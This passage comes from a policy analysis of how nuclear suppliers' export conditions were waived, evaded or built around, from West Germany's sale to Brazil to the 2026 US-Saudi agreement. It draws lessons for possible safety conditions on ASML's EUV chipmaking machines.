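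The threat could also weaken over time. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective as rival powers grow stronger, domestic politics becomes more polarised and other countries see the United States as less legitimate. ASML's leverage over buyers would also weaken if a rival learned to make or service EUV machines.

Buyers must also believe that complying will end the punishment. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a country makes a deal, and warns against withholding relief over unrelated disputes. If a chipmaker accounted for its missing chips, ASML's engineers should therefore return at once, even if the Dutch government was still arguing with the chipmaker's government about something else.

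## Why did nuclear suppliers waive their own conditions?

Nuclear suppliers waived their conditions mainly because they feared losing a sale to a competitor or wanted the buyer as an ally. A company without competitors, such as ASML in EUV machines, would have much less reason to fear losing a sale, but governments could still press it to make exceptions for their allies.

### How competition weakens conditions

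Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University in Turkey, argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that countries found it easier to get a bomb when more suppliers were competing to sell them nuclear technology.

A buyer can afford only a few reactors, so when one supplier makes a sale, the others lose one. To win the sale, a supplier may cut its price, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons programme, or offer a larger reactor, which also produces more plutonium. It may also relax its conditions, because a supplier known for strict enforcement risks losing contracts to a less careful one.

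The buyer's options grow quickly as suppliers enter the market. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten suppliers can choose four to compete against each other in 210 ways (10! ÷ (4! × 6!)). With five suppliers, there would be only five ways. These counts exaggerate the buyer's power, since many of those contests would produce much the same offer. But even a buyer that talks to only one supplier benefits from competition, because the supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

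India used this power well in the 1950s. When France proposed building it a research reactor, India hinted that other governments were interested too, and a British official worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain gave India the designs for a better reactor and more control over the technology. That July, while the United States was trying to win Indian contracts, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, visited Moscow and left the Americans guessing about what the Soviets had offered. India avoided international safeguards on its imports by making separate arrangements with each supplier. An American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant, apparently without needing an export licence.

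The great powers can limit this competition by organising the suppliers into a cartel whose members all demand the same safeguards and rarely sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. Gheorghe expects a cartel to be strongest when one great power dominates the world, and fairly strong when there are two with a mild rivalry. She expects it to be weaker when there are several great powers, even on fairly good terms, and weaker still when there are only two and they are bitter rivals. She expects the least control, and the fastest spread of nuclear weapons, when several great powers are bitter rivals.

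To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Ten countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven of them did so between 1945 and 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to form a cartel, and only two between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had helped create the NSG. After 1991, when the United States was dominant, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its arsenal.

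The pattern fits her theory, but ten countries and three periods are not much evidence. Other things changed in the 1970s, including the arrival of the NPT and the threat of American sanctions, which Miller credits. Gheorghe also treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, although relations between the superpowers were very bad in the early 1980s. Hibbs (2017) reports in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that they kept cooperating on nuclear exports anyway. Their shared fear of new nuclear powers may have mattered more than how well they got on.

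Gheorghe's theory is also more about which countries get the bomb than about when suppliers waive their conditions. Several of the most important waivers came after 1991, when she expects control to be strictest.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

In 1975, West Germany offered Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors. American companies could not match the offer because their government opposed selling either technology to countries without nuclear weapons. Brazil therefore went to West Germany for what the United States would not sell, much as Gheorghe's theory predicts.

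The theory does not explain as well why the United States could not stop the sale. Gheorghe thinks that when there are two great powers, each can restrain the suppliers on its own side. West Germany was already taking part in the London talks on export rules, but Ford and Kissinger gave priority to their other business with it. They did obtain stricter safeguards, so competition weakened the limits on what Brazil could buy more than it weakened the inspections. Brazil later learned to enrich uranium mainly through a separate programme of its own.

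### Russian fuel for India, Chinese reactors for Pakistan

When the NSG began to require full-scope safeguards in 1992, it still allowed members to honour contracts they had already signed and to supply items essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Russia and China used both exceptions more broadly than intended.

Russia wanted to sell power reactors to India, which did not accept full-scope safeguards. Russia said a 1988 agreement with India covered the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for those reactors. Russia never supplied any, and the sale went ahead.

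In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to the American-built reactors at Tarapur, arguing that the reactors needed it to operate safely. Almost every other NSG member thought this broke the rules, since any reactor needs fuel and the safety exception would cover nearly everything. Russia stopped in 2004. When it made the same argument in 2006, few members objected, because the United States was by then negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India.

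China had sold Pakistan two reactors at Chashma before it joined the NSG in 2004. On joining, it told the other members it would keep supplying fuel for those two, but did not mention plans for more reactors. In 2010 it announced that it would build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 and said its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States formally disputed this. China produced no contract and went on to build further reactors in Pakistan.

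These sales show a weakness in the cartel. NSG members need everyone's agreement to change the guidelines, but in practice they can go ahead with a sale that the others think breaks them, because the guidelines are not binding. Gheorghe overlooks this when she writes that a sale does not take place if even one member opposes it.

A government that attached conditions to sales of chipmaking machines could close this gap fairly easily. Before the conditions took effect, it could have ASML register every existing order, with the number of machines and the delivery dates, and exempt only those orders. It would also need to limit how late the delivery dates could be, or the exemption could postpone the conditions by years.

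### The 2008 exemption for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced they would negotiate a nuclear trade agreement. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, so the NSG would have to exempt it from full-scope safeguards. American officials first considered proposing criteria for India to meet. But the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell to India, eventually insisted on a special exemption without criteria, as Hibbs recounts.

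India did promise to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under permanent safeguards. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, follow the NSG's export rules and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to hold out. The holdouts wanted nuclear trade to end automatically if India tested another bomb, and they wanted the exemption to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States put diplomatic pressure on them. On September 5, 2008, India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test, and the next day the NSG approved the exemption by consensus. Under the final text, members could call for consultations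 if India tested a bomb, but they did not have to stop trading.

Competition does not explain this waiver very well. Gheorghe expects a dominant power to enforce the cartel's rules, but in 2008 the United States, the dominant power, pushed hardest to waive them. The old rule kept most of America's competitors out of India too, so the United States could have defended it without losing sales to them. The United States wanted closer ties with India, partly as a counterweight to China. The Bush administration also promised American reactor sales, but no American company had sold India a reactor by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that works to limit the spread of weapons.

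The exemption also made the rules harder to enforce against others. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China would sell them more reactors but would not announce it until the American agreement with India was complete. Once the United States had obtained an exception for India, its objections to the Chinese reactors at Chashma were less persuasive.

### Are partial commitments better than none?

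Suppliers had refused most nuclear trade with India for three decades, and India had built a nuclear arsenal anyway. It was never going to accept full-scope safeguards, which would have put inspectors at its weapons plants. Under the exemption, suppliers could export only to Indian sites under safeguards, and inspectors got permanent access to reactors that India could otherwise have kept closed to them. If suppliers had kept insisting on full-scope safeguards, they would have had neither those inspections nor the sales.

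The main objection is that India could use imported fuel in the inspected reactors and save its own uranium for its uninspected reactors, which could produce plutonium for bombs. Suppliers also gave India the right to trade, the most valuable thing they could offer, without requiring it to limit its arsenal, which left them little to bargain with.

Both arguments have some force, and they would apply to chipmakers too. Suppose a chipmaker has three fabs, each able to make 100,000 AI chips a year, and lets inspectors into two of them. The inspectors can account for 200,000 chips, which is much better than none if the supplier wants to know roughly how many chips exist. But the agreement can't prevent a secret cluster of 100,000 chips, because the chipmaker can make them all in the third fab.

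ASML could reduce the problem by servicing only the inspected fabs, much as NSG members supply only India's safeguarded sites. The chipmaker might still move spare parts and engineers to the third, uninspected fab, so a partial agreement would need to cover both. The agreement would be more useful if that fab had only older machines.

### Why the NSG never made the Additional Protocol a general condition

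The Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities, has existed since 1997. In 2000 the NSG encouraged countries to adopt it, and by 2005 the group was discussing whether to require it for all nuclear exports. Most members were in favour, according to *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021), but all 48 have to agree.

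A strict rule would have hurt some NSG members. Argentina, Brazil and Belarus had nuclear power but no protocol in force, so it would have barred them from importing fuel and parts for their reactors. China would have had to stop selling reactors to Pakistan. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes a few NSG members, objected that the NPT entitles its parties to nuclear trade without any such condition.

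A few governments that stood to lose from the rule could block it, even though most others would have lost nothing. In June 2021, 57 members of the United Nations had no protocol in force, but only five of them had power reactors planned, under construction or running: Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan.

As a compromise, Bowen suggests that the NSG could accept a regional inspection arrangement instead of the protocol, as it did for enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, or exempt existing contracts. It could also announce the rule several years ahead to give countries time to adopt the protocol. A deadline seems the best of these, since a regional arrangement gives inspectors weaker rights and China has shown that a supplier can use an exemption for existing contracts to justify new sales. But a deadline would not help with countries that had already decided against the protocol.

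By September 2026, 144 countries had ratified a protocol, but the NSG still required one only for enrichment and reprocessing exports. The United States, long one of the protocol's strongest supporters, had stopped insisting that Saudi Arabia adopt one.

### Saudi Arabia gets easier terms

By Gheorghe's count, Saudi Arabia was the only country in 2014 still trying to acquire the means to build a bomb at short notice. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. Talks on American nuclear exports stalled for more than a decade because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing.

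In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement without either condition. It appears to contain all nine conditions that American law requires. For countries without an Additional Protocol, Congress also requires the president to submit a report on why the agreement would serve national security and not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. President Trump sent that report in November 2025.

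According to the Arms Control Association's analysis of the text that the administration sent to Congress on August 24, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5 percent, which is enough for most power reactors. After a second study, the limit could rise to 20 percent, a level at which most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium has already been done.

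The United States would not share centrifuge designs. According to press reports, it might build and run a "black box" plant whose technology Saudi staff could not see. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study came out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. Two confidential side letters may settle such details.

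Saudi Arabia accepted a special safeguards agreement instead of the protocol. The IAEA would carry it out at sites where the two countries work together. The table compares the agreement's terms with the protocol's. It also draws on a November 2026 issue brief in which the Arms Control Association urged the Senate to reject the deal.

| What inspectors may want to do | Additional Protocol | Saudi agreement |
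|---|---|---|
| Visit at short notice | Yes, anywhere on a nuclear site | Only at covered sites, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there |
| Check a suspected secret site | They can request access | No assured access; the two governments and the IAEA would consult |
| See a centrifuge workshop that holds no nuclear material | Yes | Not outside the covered sites |
| Visit uranium mines and mills | Yes | Apparently not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
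| Take environmental samples | Yes, including over wide areas | Only at specific locations |

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* includes conflicting views on how much this matters. One contributor thinks the United States has an effective veto over enrichment, since Saudi Arabia appears to have promised to work only with suppliers that Washington approves. Another warns that the inspections depend on that promise, because the special agreement would not cover a site where Saudi Arabia secretly worked with another country.

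Competition clearly influenced the terms. Saudi Arabia had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presented the agreement largely as an opportunity for American exporters. The agreement's defenders say that, without it, Russia or China would realistically have built the Saudi programme, under weaker conditions and with less American influence.

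That argument is reasonable for reactors but weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and under NSG guidelines they should not do so unless the country adopts the protocol or a suitable regional arrangement. Both might also prefer to sell it fuel. The United States seems to have made concessions on enrichment, where it had little competition, partly to win business in the highly competitive reactor market.

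The agreement had not taken effect by early December 2026. Two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on their resolution to block it (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although its text contains no such condition.

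### South Korea asks for more

South Korea has accepted the Additional Protocol and has followed American rules on enrichment and reprocessing for decades. In talks on its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, it asked for advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel but did not get it, according to Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. The agreement lets South Korea enrich American uranium to just below 20 percent only if both governments agree in writing.

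At a summit in October 2025, the two presidents agreed to widen South Korea's rights. Park (2026) reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that formal talks on carrying out the summit's agreements began in June 2026. The South Korean journalist Yoo Shin-mo (2026) reports in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'* ("South Korea–US nuclear talks run into difficulty") that by July the nuclear talks were going much more slowly than expected.

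South Koreans have taken an interest in the Saudi agreement. If Saudi Arabia can get a path to enrichment after threatening to build a bomb and rejecting the protocol, it is hard to explain why South Korea, which accepts full inspections, should wait longer. The United Arab Emirates has an even better case for asking for the same. It gave up enrichment in 2009, but the United States promised to discuss changing their agreement if another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons got better terms.

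### Would a single supplier avoid the problem?

According to Gheorghe, buyers can play suppliers off against each other unless there is only one seller. She says this has hardly ever happened in the nuclear market, but ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. If TSMC rejected ASML's safety conditions, it could not buy the machines from anyone else.

TSMC could still use competition in other products as leverage, as Saudi Arabia did. It might threaten to switch its orders for immersion DUV machines from ASML to Nikon unless ASML dropped the conditions on EUV. Nikon makes too few machines for this to be a serious threat today, but it would become one if Nikon expanded.

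Allies could put much more pressure on the Dutch government. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all have chipmakers that use EUV, and any of the three governments could ask for an exemption on national security grounds. The United States has already pressed the Netherlands over exports to China. A Dutch minister would then face much the same choice as Ford did over Brazil, between a safety condition and good relations with an important ally. ASML's lack of competitors would not make that choice any easier.

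An exemption for one chipmaker would quickly lead to requests from others. If Intel no longer had to admit inspectors, Samsung would complain that it still did. The Dutch government could discourage such requests by promising every buyer that any exemption would apply to all of them. A minister could then tell an ally that an exception for its chipmaker would end the whole policy. But the United States made a similar promise to the United Arab Emirates and still offered Saudi Arabia better terms. And if the Dutch government did give way, it would have to drop the condition for every chipmaker.

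## Which countries built around nuclear controls, and what did it cost them?

Until the 1970s the United States enriched almost all the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. Its European allies then built their own enrichment plants to avoid depending on it. Several countries that suppliers had refused or cut off built plants in secret, most of them within about seven years, though Iran took about 20.

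### How Europe stopped depending on American fuel

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States sold reactors and fuel but kept its enrichment technology secret. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives two reasons. A country with its own enrichment plant could make uranium for a bomb. It would also stop needing American fuel, and the United States was counting on that need to make buyers respect safeguards.

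France would not accept this arrangement. In late 1954 it asked Britain for help building an enrichment plant, but the United States objected, citing a wartime agreement with Britain on nuclear secrets, and the talks collapsed. France then proposed a joint plant to its partners in what became the European Economic Community. The United States offered them plenty of cheap enriched uranium from plants it had built for its weapons programme, and the joint plant was never built. In 1960 France began building a plant alone, despite strong American opposition, and brought it into operation between 1964 and 1967.

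Cheap American fuel seems to have done more than secrecy to discourage countries from building their own plants. France wanted uranium for weapons and was willing to pay for a plant to produce it. Its neighbours mostly wanted electricity, so they had little reason to spend heavily on making fuel that the United States sold cheaply.

By the late 1960s an independent supply looked more attractive. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the American plants used. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, the three signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970, which set up a joint company called Urenco. SIPRI says they wanted an enrichment service independent of the United States and expected it to be profitable. Each government could veto sensitive decisions, such as sharing the technology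 with another country.

In 1973 France formed a rival company, Eurodif, with partners from Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden. Eurodif chose the older enrichment method, which is economical only in a very large plant, so it needed partners who would both invest and promise to buy the fuel. The plant could eventually do up to 10.8 million units of enrichment work a year, according to the European Commission (2004). In 1974 an American consortium expected its planned plant of 9 million units to cost nearly $3 billion, so Eurodif's partners were probably committing to a similar sum.

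### The closed order book

American policy gave customers more reasons to buy elsewhere. By the summer of 1974, the three American plants had contracts to fuel reactors with a total capacity of 323,000 megawatts, the most they could supply even after planned improvements. "We closed the order book," an official recalled in a transcript in the NRC's files. The government wanted private companies to build the next plant, but none had yet committed to doing so.

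Several American agencies studied the problem together that year, and the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* gives their findings. The president had assured foreign customers that the United States would meet their future needs, but they clearly preferred contracts. The delay was encouraging them to buy elsewhere, expand their own research or form alliances with other countries to enrich uranium. The agencies warned that lost business would be hard to win back.

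They also worried about losing influence. A country that bought American fuel had to accept safeguards even on reactors that other countries had built, and the need to refuel gave it a reason to keep its promises. If it could get fuel elsewhere, the United States would lose this influence.

The three governments behind Urenco signed their treaty four years before the order book closed, so the closure can't explain why Urenco exists. It did make Eurodif's fuel easier to sell. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law article, similarly allows that the American monopoly might have eroded anyway, but finds that American policies undoubtedly sped this up.

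The shortage never came, because countries built fewer reactors than planners had expected and the new European plants added to the supply. GAO described the result as a "buyers market", with the American plants running at about 40 percent of capacity.

*Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), reports that the American share of the market had slipped to 60 percent by 1983. The United States had to charge $140 per unit of enrichment work to cover its costs, while foreign suppliers charged between $100 and $120. A large reactor needed around 100,000 units a year, so a power company without a binding American contract could save $2 million to $4 million a year by switching. France, by contrast, had paid heavily in the 1960s to avoid depending on the United States.

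Buyers still faced conditions, because the governments behind Urenco and Eurodif took part in the London talks and demanded safeguards too. Urenco's Dutch partners would not let West Germany sell the company's centrifuges to Brazil, so the Germans offered a less proven method instead. But the United States could no longer set the terms alone. Once Europe had made real progress on enrichment, the United States offered to help build a plant there with American technology. The Europeans were sceptical, and the offer lapsed.

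The United States never recovered its position in uranium enrichment. According to the Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, the company that took over the country's plants closed them and went bankrupt, and the United States came to rely partly on Russia, whose state company controls about 40 percent of the world market. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* reports that Urenco had €21.3 billion in orders when it announced its 2025 results, with some running into the 2040s.

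The shortage of ASML's machines makes a threat to withhold them more believable, but the American experience suggests that customers are also most willing to pay for an alternative during a shortage. A supplier that added safety conditions while its customers were already waiting years for machines would give them a second reason to look elsewhere. It could reduce that risk by giving buyers who accepted the conditions a firm delivery date.

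### Countries that relied mainly on their own industry

Urenco's founders were rich allies of the United States and could work in the open. Countries that suppliers distrusted had less help, and their results varied much more.

South Africa announced in 1970 that it had developed its own way of enriching uranium, before any country cut off its fuel. The United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1976, and after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 it also withheld fuel for a power station that French companies were building near Cape Town. By then a South African pilot plant was making weapons-grade uranium, and the country went on to build six bombs. It bought the power station's fuel in Europe. It also built a larger plant to make its own reactor fuel, but the plant could not compete with foreign suppliers and closed in 1995.

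Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant in 1978, the year the new American law interrupted fuel supplies for its research reactors. The military government announced success in November 1983, a few weeks before it handed power to civilians. The plant had shown that Argentina could enrich uranium, but it had produced very little and was still far from a dependable source. Argentina also bought enriched uranium from the Soviet Union and China.

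Brazil got enrichment technology from West Germany, but it proved disappointing and came with inspectors. In 1979 the armed forces started a parallel programme without the German technology or the inspectors. The navy first enriched uranium with its own centrifuges in 1982, and the president announced the achievement in 1987. Brazil later installed the navy's machines at Resende, the planned site for the German equipment. The parallel programme used some imported parts, but Brazilian engineers did most of the work.

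India had to finish reactors rather than build an enrichment plant. Canada withdrew after India's 1974 nuclear test, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan incomplete. India finished it and began operating it commercially in 1981. In 1983 India started up a reactor near Madras (now Chennai) that it had built without Canada's help, though to much the same design.

Heavy water was harder to obtain. India's production plants ran late, and an explosion damaged one of them in 1977. India imported some heavy water from the Soviet Union under safeguards and reportedly got more in secret through a German broker. By the late 1990s it was making enough to export. The main drawback of India's independence was slow growth. The government had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had less than 3,000. In 2008, when suppliers exempted India from their rules, many of its reactors were running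 well below capacity because of a uranium shortage that engineers could do little about.

### Countries that bought what they could not make

Pakistan depended far more on foreign companies. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* says he got access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. He returned home at the end of 1975, and Pakistan sent agents to its embassies to buy equipment.

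The magazine suggests that Pakistan may have turned to enrichment because the United States was pressing other countries not to help it with reprocessing. Pakistan's agents bought parts one at a time from firms in the Netherlands, Switzerland, West Germany, Britain and elsewhere. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, so the seller often needed no licence. Britain tightened its rules on one such product in 1978, after a member of parliament asked about an order. The Zangger Committee didn't publish a detailed list of centrifuge parts until 1984, and by then Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium.

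European governments had set up Urenco to avoid American control, and its technology then helped Pakistan escape foreign control altogether. If there had been a single American supplier, fewer contractors and employees could have stolen the designs.

Iraq tried to do the same after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981 and France did not rebuild it. Iraq worked in secret on several ways to enrich uranium, including one that the United States had given up soon after the Second World War. In the late 1980s German engineers helped it with centrifuges. Iraq spent billions of dollars and employed thousands of people, but by the Gulf War of 1991 it had made only small quantities of enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb.

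In the 1970s the Shah of Iran planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power, including six to eight American reactors worth about $6.8 billion. According to Cleary, American negotiators wanted a veto over reprocessing and suggested that Iran share any reprocessing plant with other countries. Iran rejected both, and American officials had reason to be careful because Iran was also dealing with France and West Germany. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately called the shared plant a "fraud", since Iran could expel its foreign partners and keep the plant.

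Iran had also bought into Eurodif, taking over Sweden's 10 percent share in 1975 after Sweden dropped out. After the revolution of 1979, the new government first cancelled its fuel purchases and asked for its money back, then demanded uranium instead. France refused, and the two countries settled the dispute only in 1991. Iranian officials have cited the dispute ever since as proof that they could not rely on foreign fuel.

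West German builders also abandoned a half-finished power station in Iran, and the United States persuaded other suppliers not to supply the country. Iran began work on centrifuges in 1985 and bought designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to the level that power reactors use.

The table also includes France and China, whose plants SIPRI describes. Dates are approximate because governments hid much of the work. A "working capability" means the first useful enriched uranium or, for India, the first power reactor built without help from its former supplier.

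| Country | Refusal or cut-off | Route taken | Years to a working capability | Were foreign parts or materials still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1955: Britain ended talks after American objections | Built its own plant from 1960 | 9 to 12 | Apparently few |
| China | 1959: the Soviet Union withdrew its help | Finished the plant the Soviets had helped to start | 5 | Yes, from before the break |
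| India | 1974: Canada ended cooperation | Built reactors to a similar design | 9 | Yes, mainly heavy water |
| Brazil | 1975: suppliers withheld centrifuges | Separate navy programme from 1979 | 7 | Some |
| South Africa | 1976: the United States stopped research reactor fuel | Own process, already well advanced | 2 | Some, and fuel for its power station |
| Pakistan | 1976: Canada stopped fuel and the United States opposed the French plant | Centrifuges based on European designs | About 6 | Yes, many |
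| Argentina | 1978: the United States interrupted research reactor fuel | Secret enrichment plant | 5, on a very small scale | Few parts, but it bought enriched uranium |
| Iraq | 1981: France did not rebuild the bombed reactor | Several secret methods | None within 10 years | Yes, many |
| Iran | Early 1980s: several suppliers refused | Centrifuges from Khan's network | 21, counting from 1985 | Yes, many at first |

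These times don't measure how much the refusals slowed each country, since any enrichment plant takes years to build. Pakistan and Iran can be roughly compared because both began with centrifuges of the same European origin. Iran took about 15 years longer. Tighter export rules may explain part of the difference, but Iran was also fighting Iraq until 1988, and Pakistan had Khan and a stronger reason to hurry.

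### Kemp's case that controls no longer work

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues that governments rely far too much on withholding technology. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he described 21 programmes and said his team had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

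According to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 succeeded with minimal resources, which is a different measure because a country with a small budget can still get foreign help.

Kemp concludes that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nearly every country now has the technical ability to build a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, even without foreign assistance or export-controlled material. A small secret plant is also very hard to detect. He thinks the difficult part today is running a research programme well, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. He wants governments to pay more attention to why a country wants a bomb, such as fear of a neighbour or a desire for status.

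Kemp shows convincingly that many countries can build a centrifuge, but it is less clear that controls have stopped mattering. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, describes the 20 countries in Kemp's count as states that built enrichment facilities. If so, the count leaves out governments that gave up early or never tried because the project looked too hard, much as a count of sanctions imposed leaves out threats that worked.

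Many of the successful countries on Kemp's list, such as Italy and Sweden, also had good engineers and no enemies trying to stop them. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, found that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which were among the countries that worried suppliers most, could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on buying abroad. Kemp could reply that they bought parts because it was quicker and would have learned to make them if they had to, which may be true, but learning would have taken time.

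According to Jenkins's summary, Kemp accepts that controls force countries to develop the technology themselves and solve the problems that come up, and that they make high-performance machines harder to build. But he argues that controls can only hinder countries, not stop them.

### What is delay worth?

Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks supply controls matter more than critics admit. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), she argues that even when controls fail to stop a country's nuclear program, they have important secondary effects, slowing the work and leaving leaders frustrated with it.

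Her book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) helps explain why this could change the outcome. Koch describes a series of decisions to speed up or reverse course, rather than the single decision and race to finish that people often imagine. These decisions depend partly on what scientists and soldiers tell their leaders. The Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024) also describes the path to a bomb as often halting. A programme that takes 15 years instead of five gives its government many more chances to reconsider, and the country may have a different government by then.

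Argentina and Brazil fit the argument that delay leaves time for political change. Neither had a bomb when its military rulers left office, in 1983 and 1985, and their civilian successors opened their nuclear plants to each other and then to the IAEA. If the generals had been able to buy what they wanted in 1975, the civilians might have inherited weapons and found them harder to give up. But political change can undo a programme even without delay. South Africa finished its bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

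Other programmes also ended early. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but never got a plant working, and gave up its programme in 2003. Jenkins counts nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work. Seven of them, all but Iraq and Syria, abandoned it by choice or under persuasion, well before they had a weapon. He seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Including it would make the count seven out of ten.

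Controls don't explain all of this. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) points out that most countries that acquired the technology to make bomb material then delayed or gave up building a bomb. Controls had already failed to keep the technology from these countries, so something else must have held them back. Kemp thinks many were content to have the option of building a bomb, and valued their trade and security ties with countries such as the United States.

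Still, delay can be useful even if nobody knows what will happen in the meantime. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* compares it to medicine, where nobody criticises doctors who prolong life for failing to make people immortal. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Delaying Doomsday*, a review of a book on abandoned nuclear programmes, sums up the book's advice as making weapons harder to get and easier to give up. Making them easier to give up is important because a government that expects no reward for stopping may use the extra years to finish building a weapon.

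RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* reaches a similar conclusion about AI. As the cost of a dangerous capability falls, more people have a reason to acquire it. Export controls raise that cost and delay the capability's spread for a limited time. A five-year delay would be short in the history of nuclear weapons, but in AI it might cover the whole period in which governments have to work out safety rules for the first very powerful systems. Governments would need a plan for using that time, or the delay would be wasted.

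### Delay, added cost and lost influence

Delay and added cost usually come together, but they affect countries differently. A government that wants a bomb badly enough will spend almost any amount, so delay matters more to the supplier. Pakistan paid despite being poor. A power company cares much more about cost, which is why cheap American fuel kept most of Europe from building a plant in the 1950s. A supplier could therefore discourage companies from building around its controls by keeping its terms generous, but this would do little to deter a government that saw independence as a matter of national survival.

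The lost influence can last much longer. Once a buyer has a substitute, the supplier can no longer get concessions from it, even on matters unrelated to the original refusal. The 1974 interagency study described how fuel contracts let Washington put safeguards on reactors other countries had built. When customers moved to Urenco or Eurodif, Washington lost its say over those reactors too.

For the same reason, a refusal may do more damage than it first appears to. Suppose a supplier's fuel contracts let it inspect ten reactors in a country. It refuses to supply an eleventh, and the country builds an enrichment plant, which takes eight years. The refusal has kept the eleventh reactor without fuel for that time, but the country can now fuel all eleven itself, and the supplier may lose its influence over the ten it used to inspect. Whether the refusal was worthwhile depends on how dangerous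 the eleventh reactor was and whether the country would have built the plant anyway.

A country that builds around the controls can also become a supplier. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea without requiring any safeguards. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) found that traditional controls barely affected this kind of secondary supply, though they sometimes slowed it or made it more expensive. Urenco was also a substitute for American supply, but the three governments behind it cared about the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers should therefore care who builds the substitute. A company that broke ASML's monopoly would harm a safety policy much less if it was in an allied country and accepted the same conditions than if it broke the monopoly to avoid them.

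Lenient suppliers can't stop every country from seeking nuclear independence. France wanted it even when American fuel was cheap, and South Africa started on enrichment before it lost its supply. But sudden changes in terms, a halt to new orders and the dispute over Eurodif's uranium all gave governments good arguments for spending on independence.

### What made nuclear technology easy to build around?

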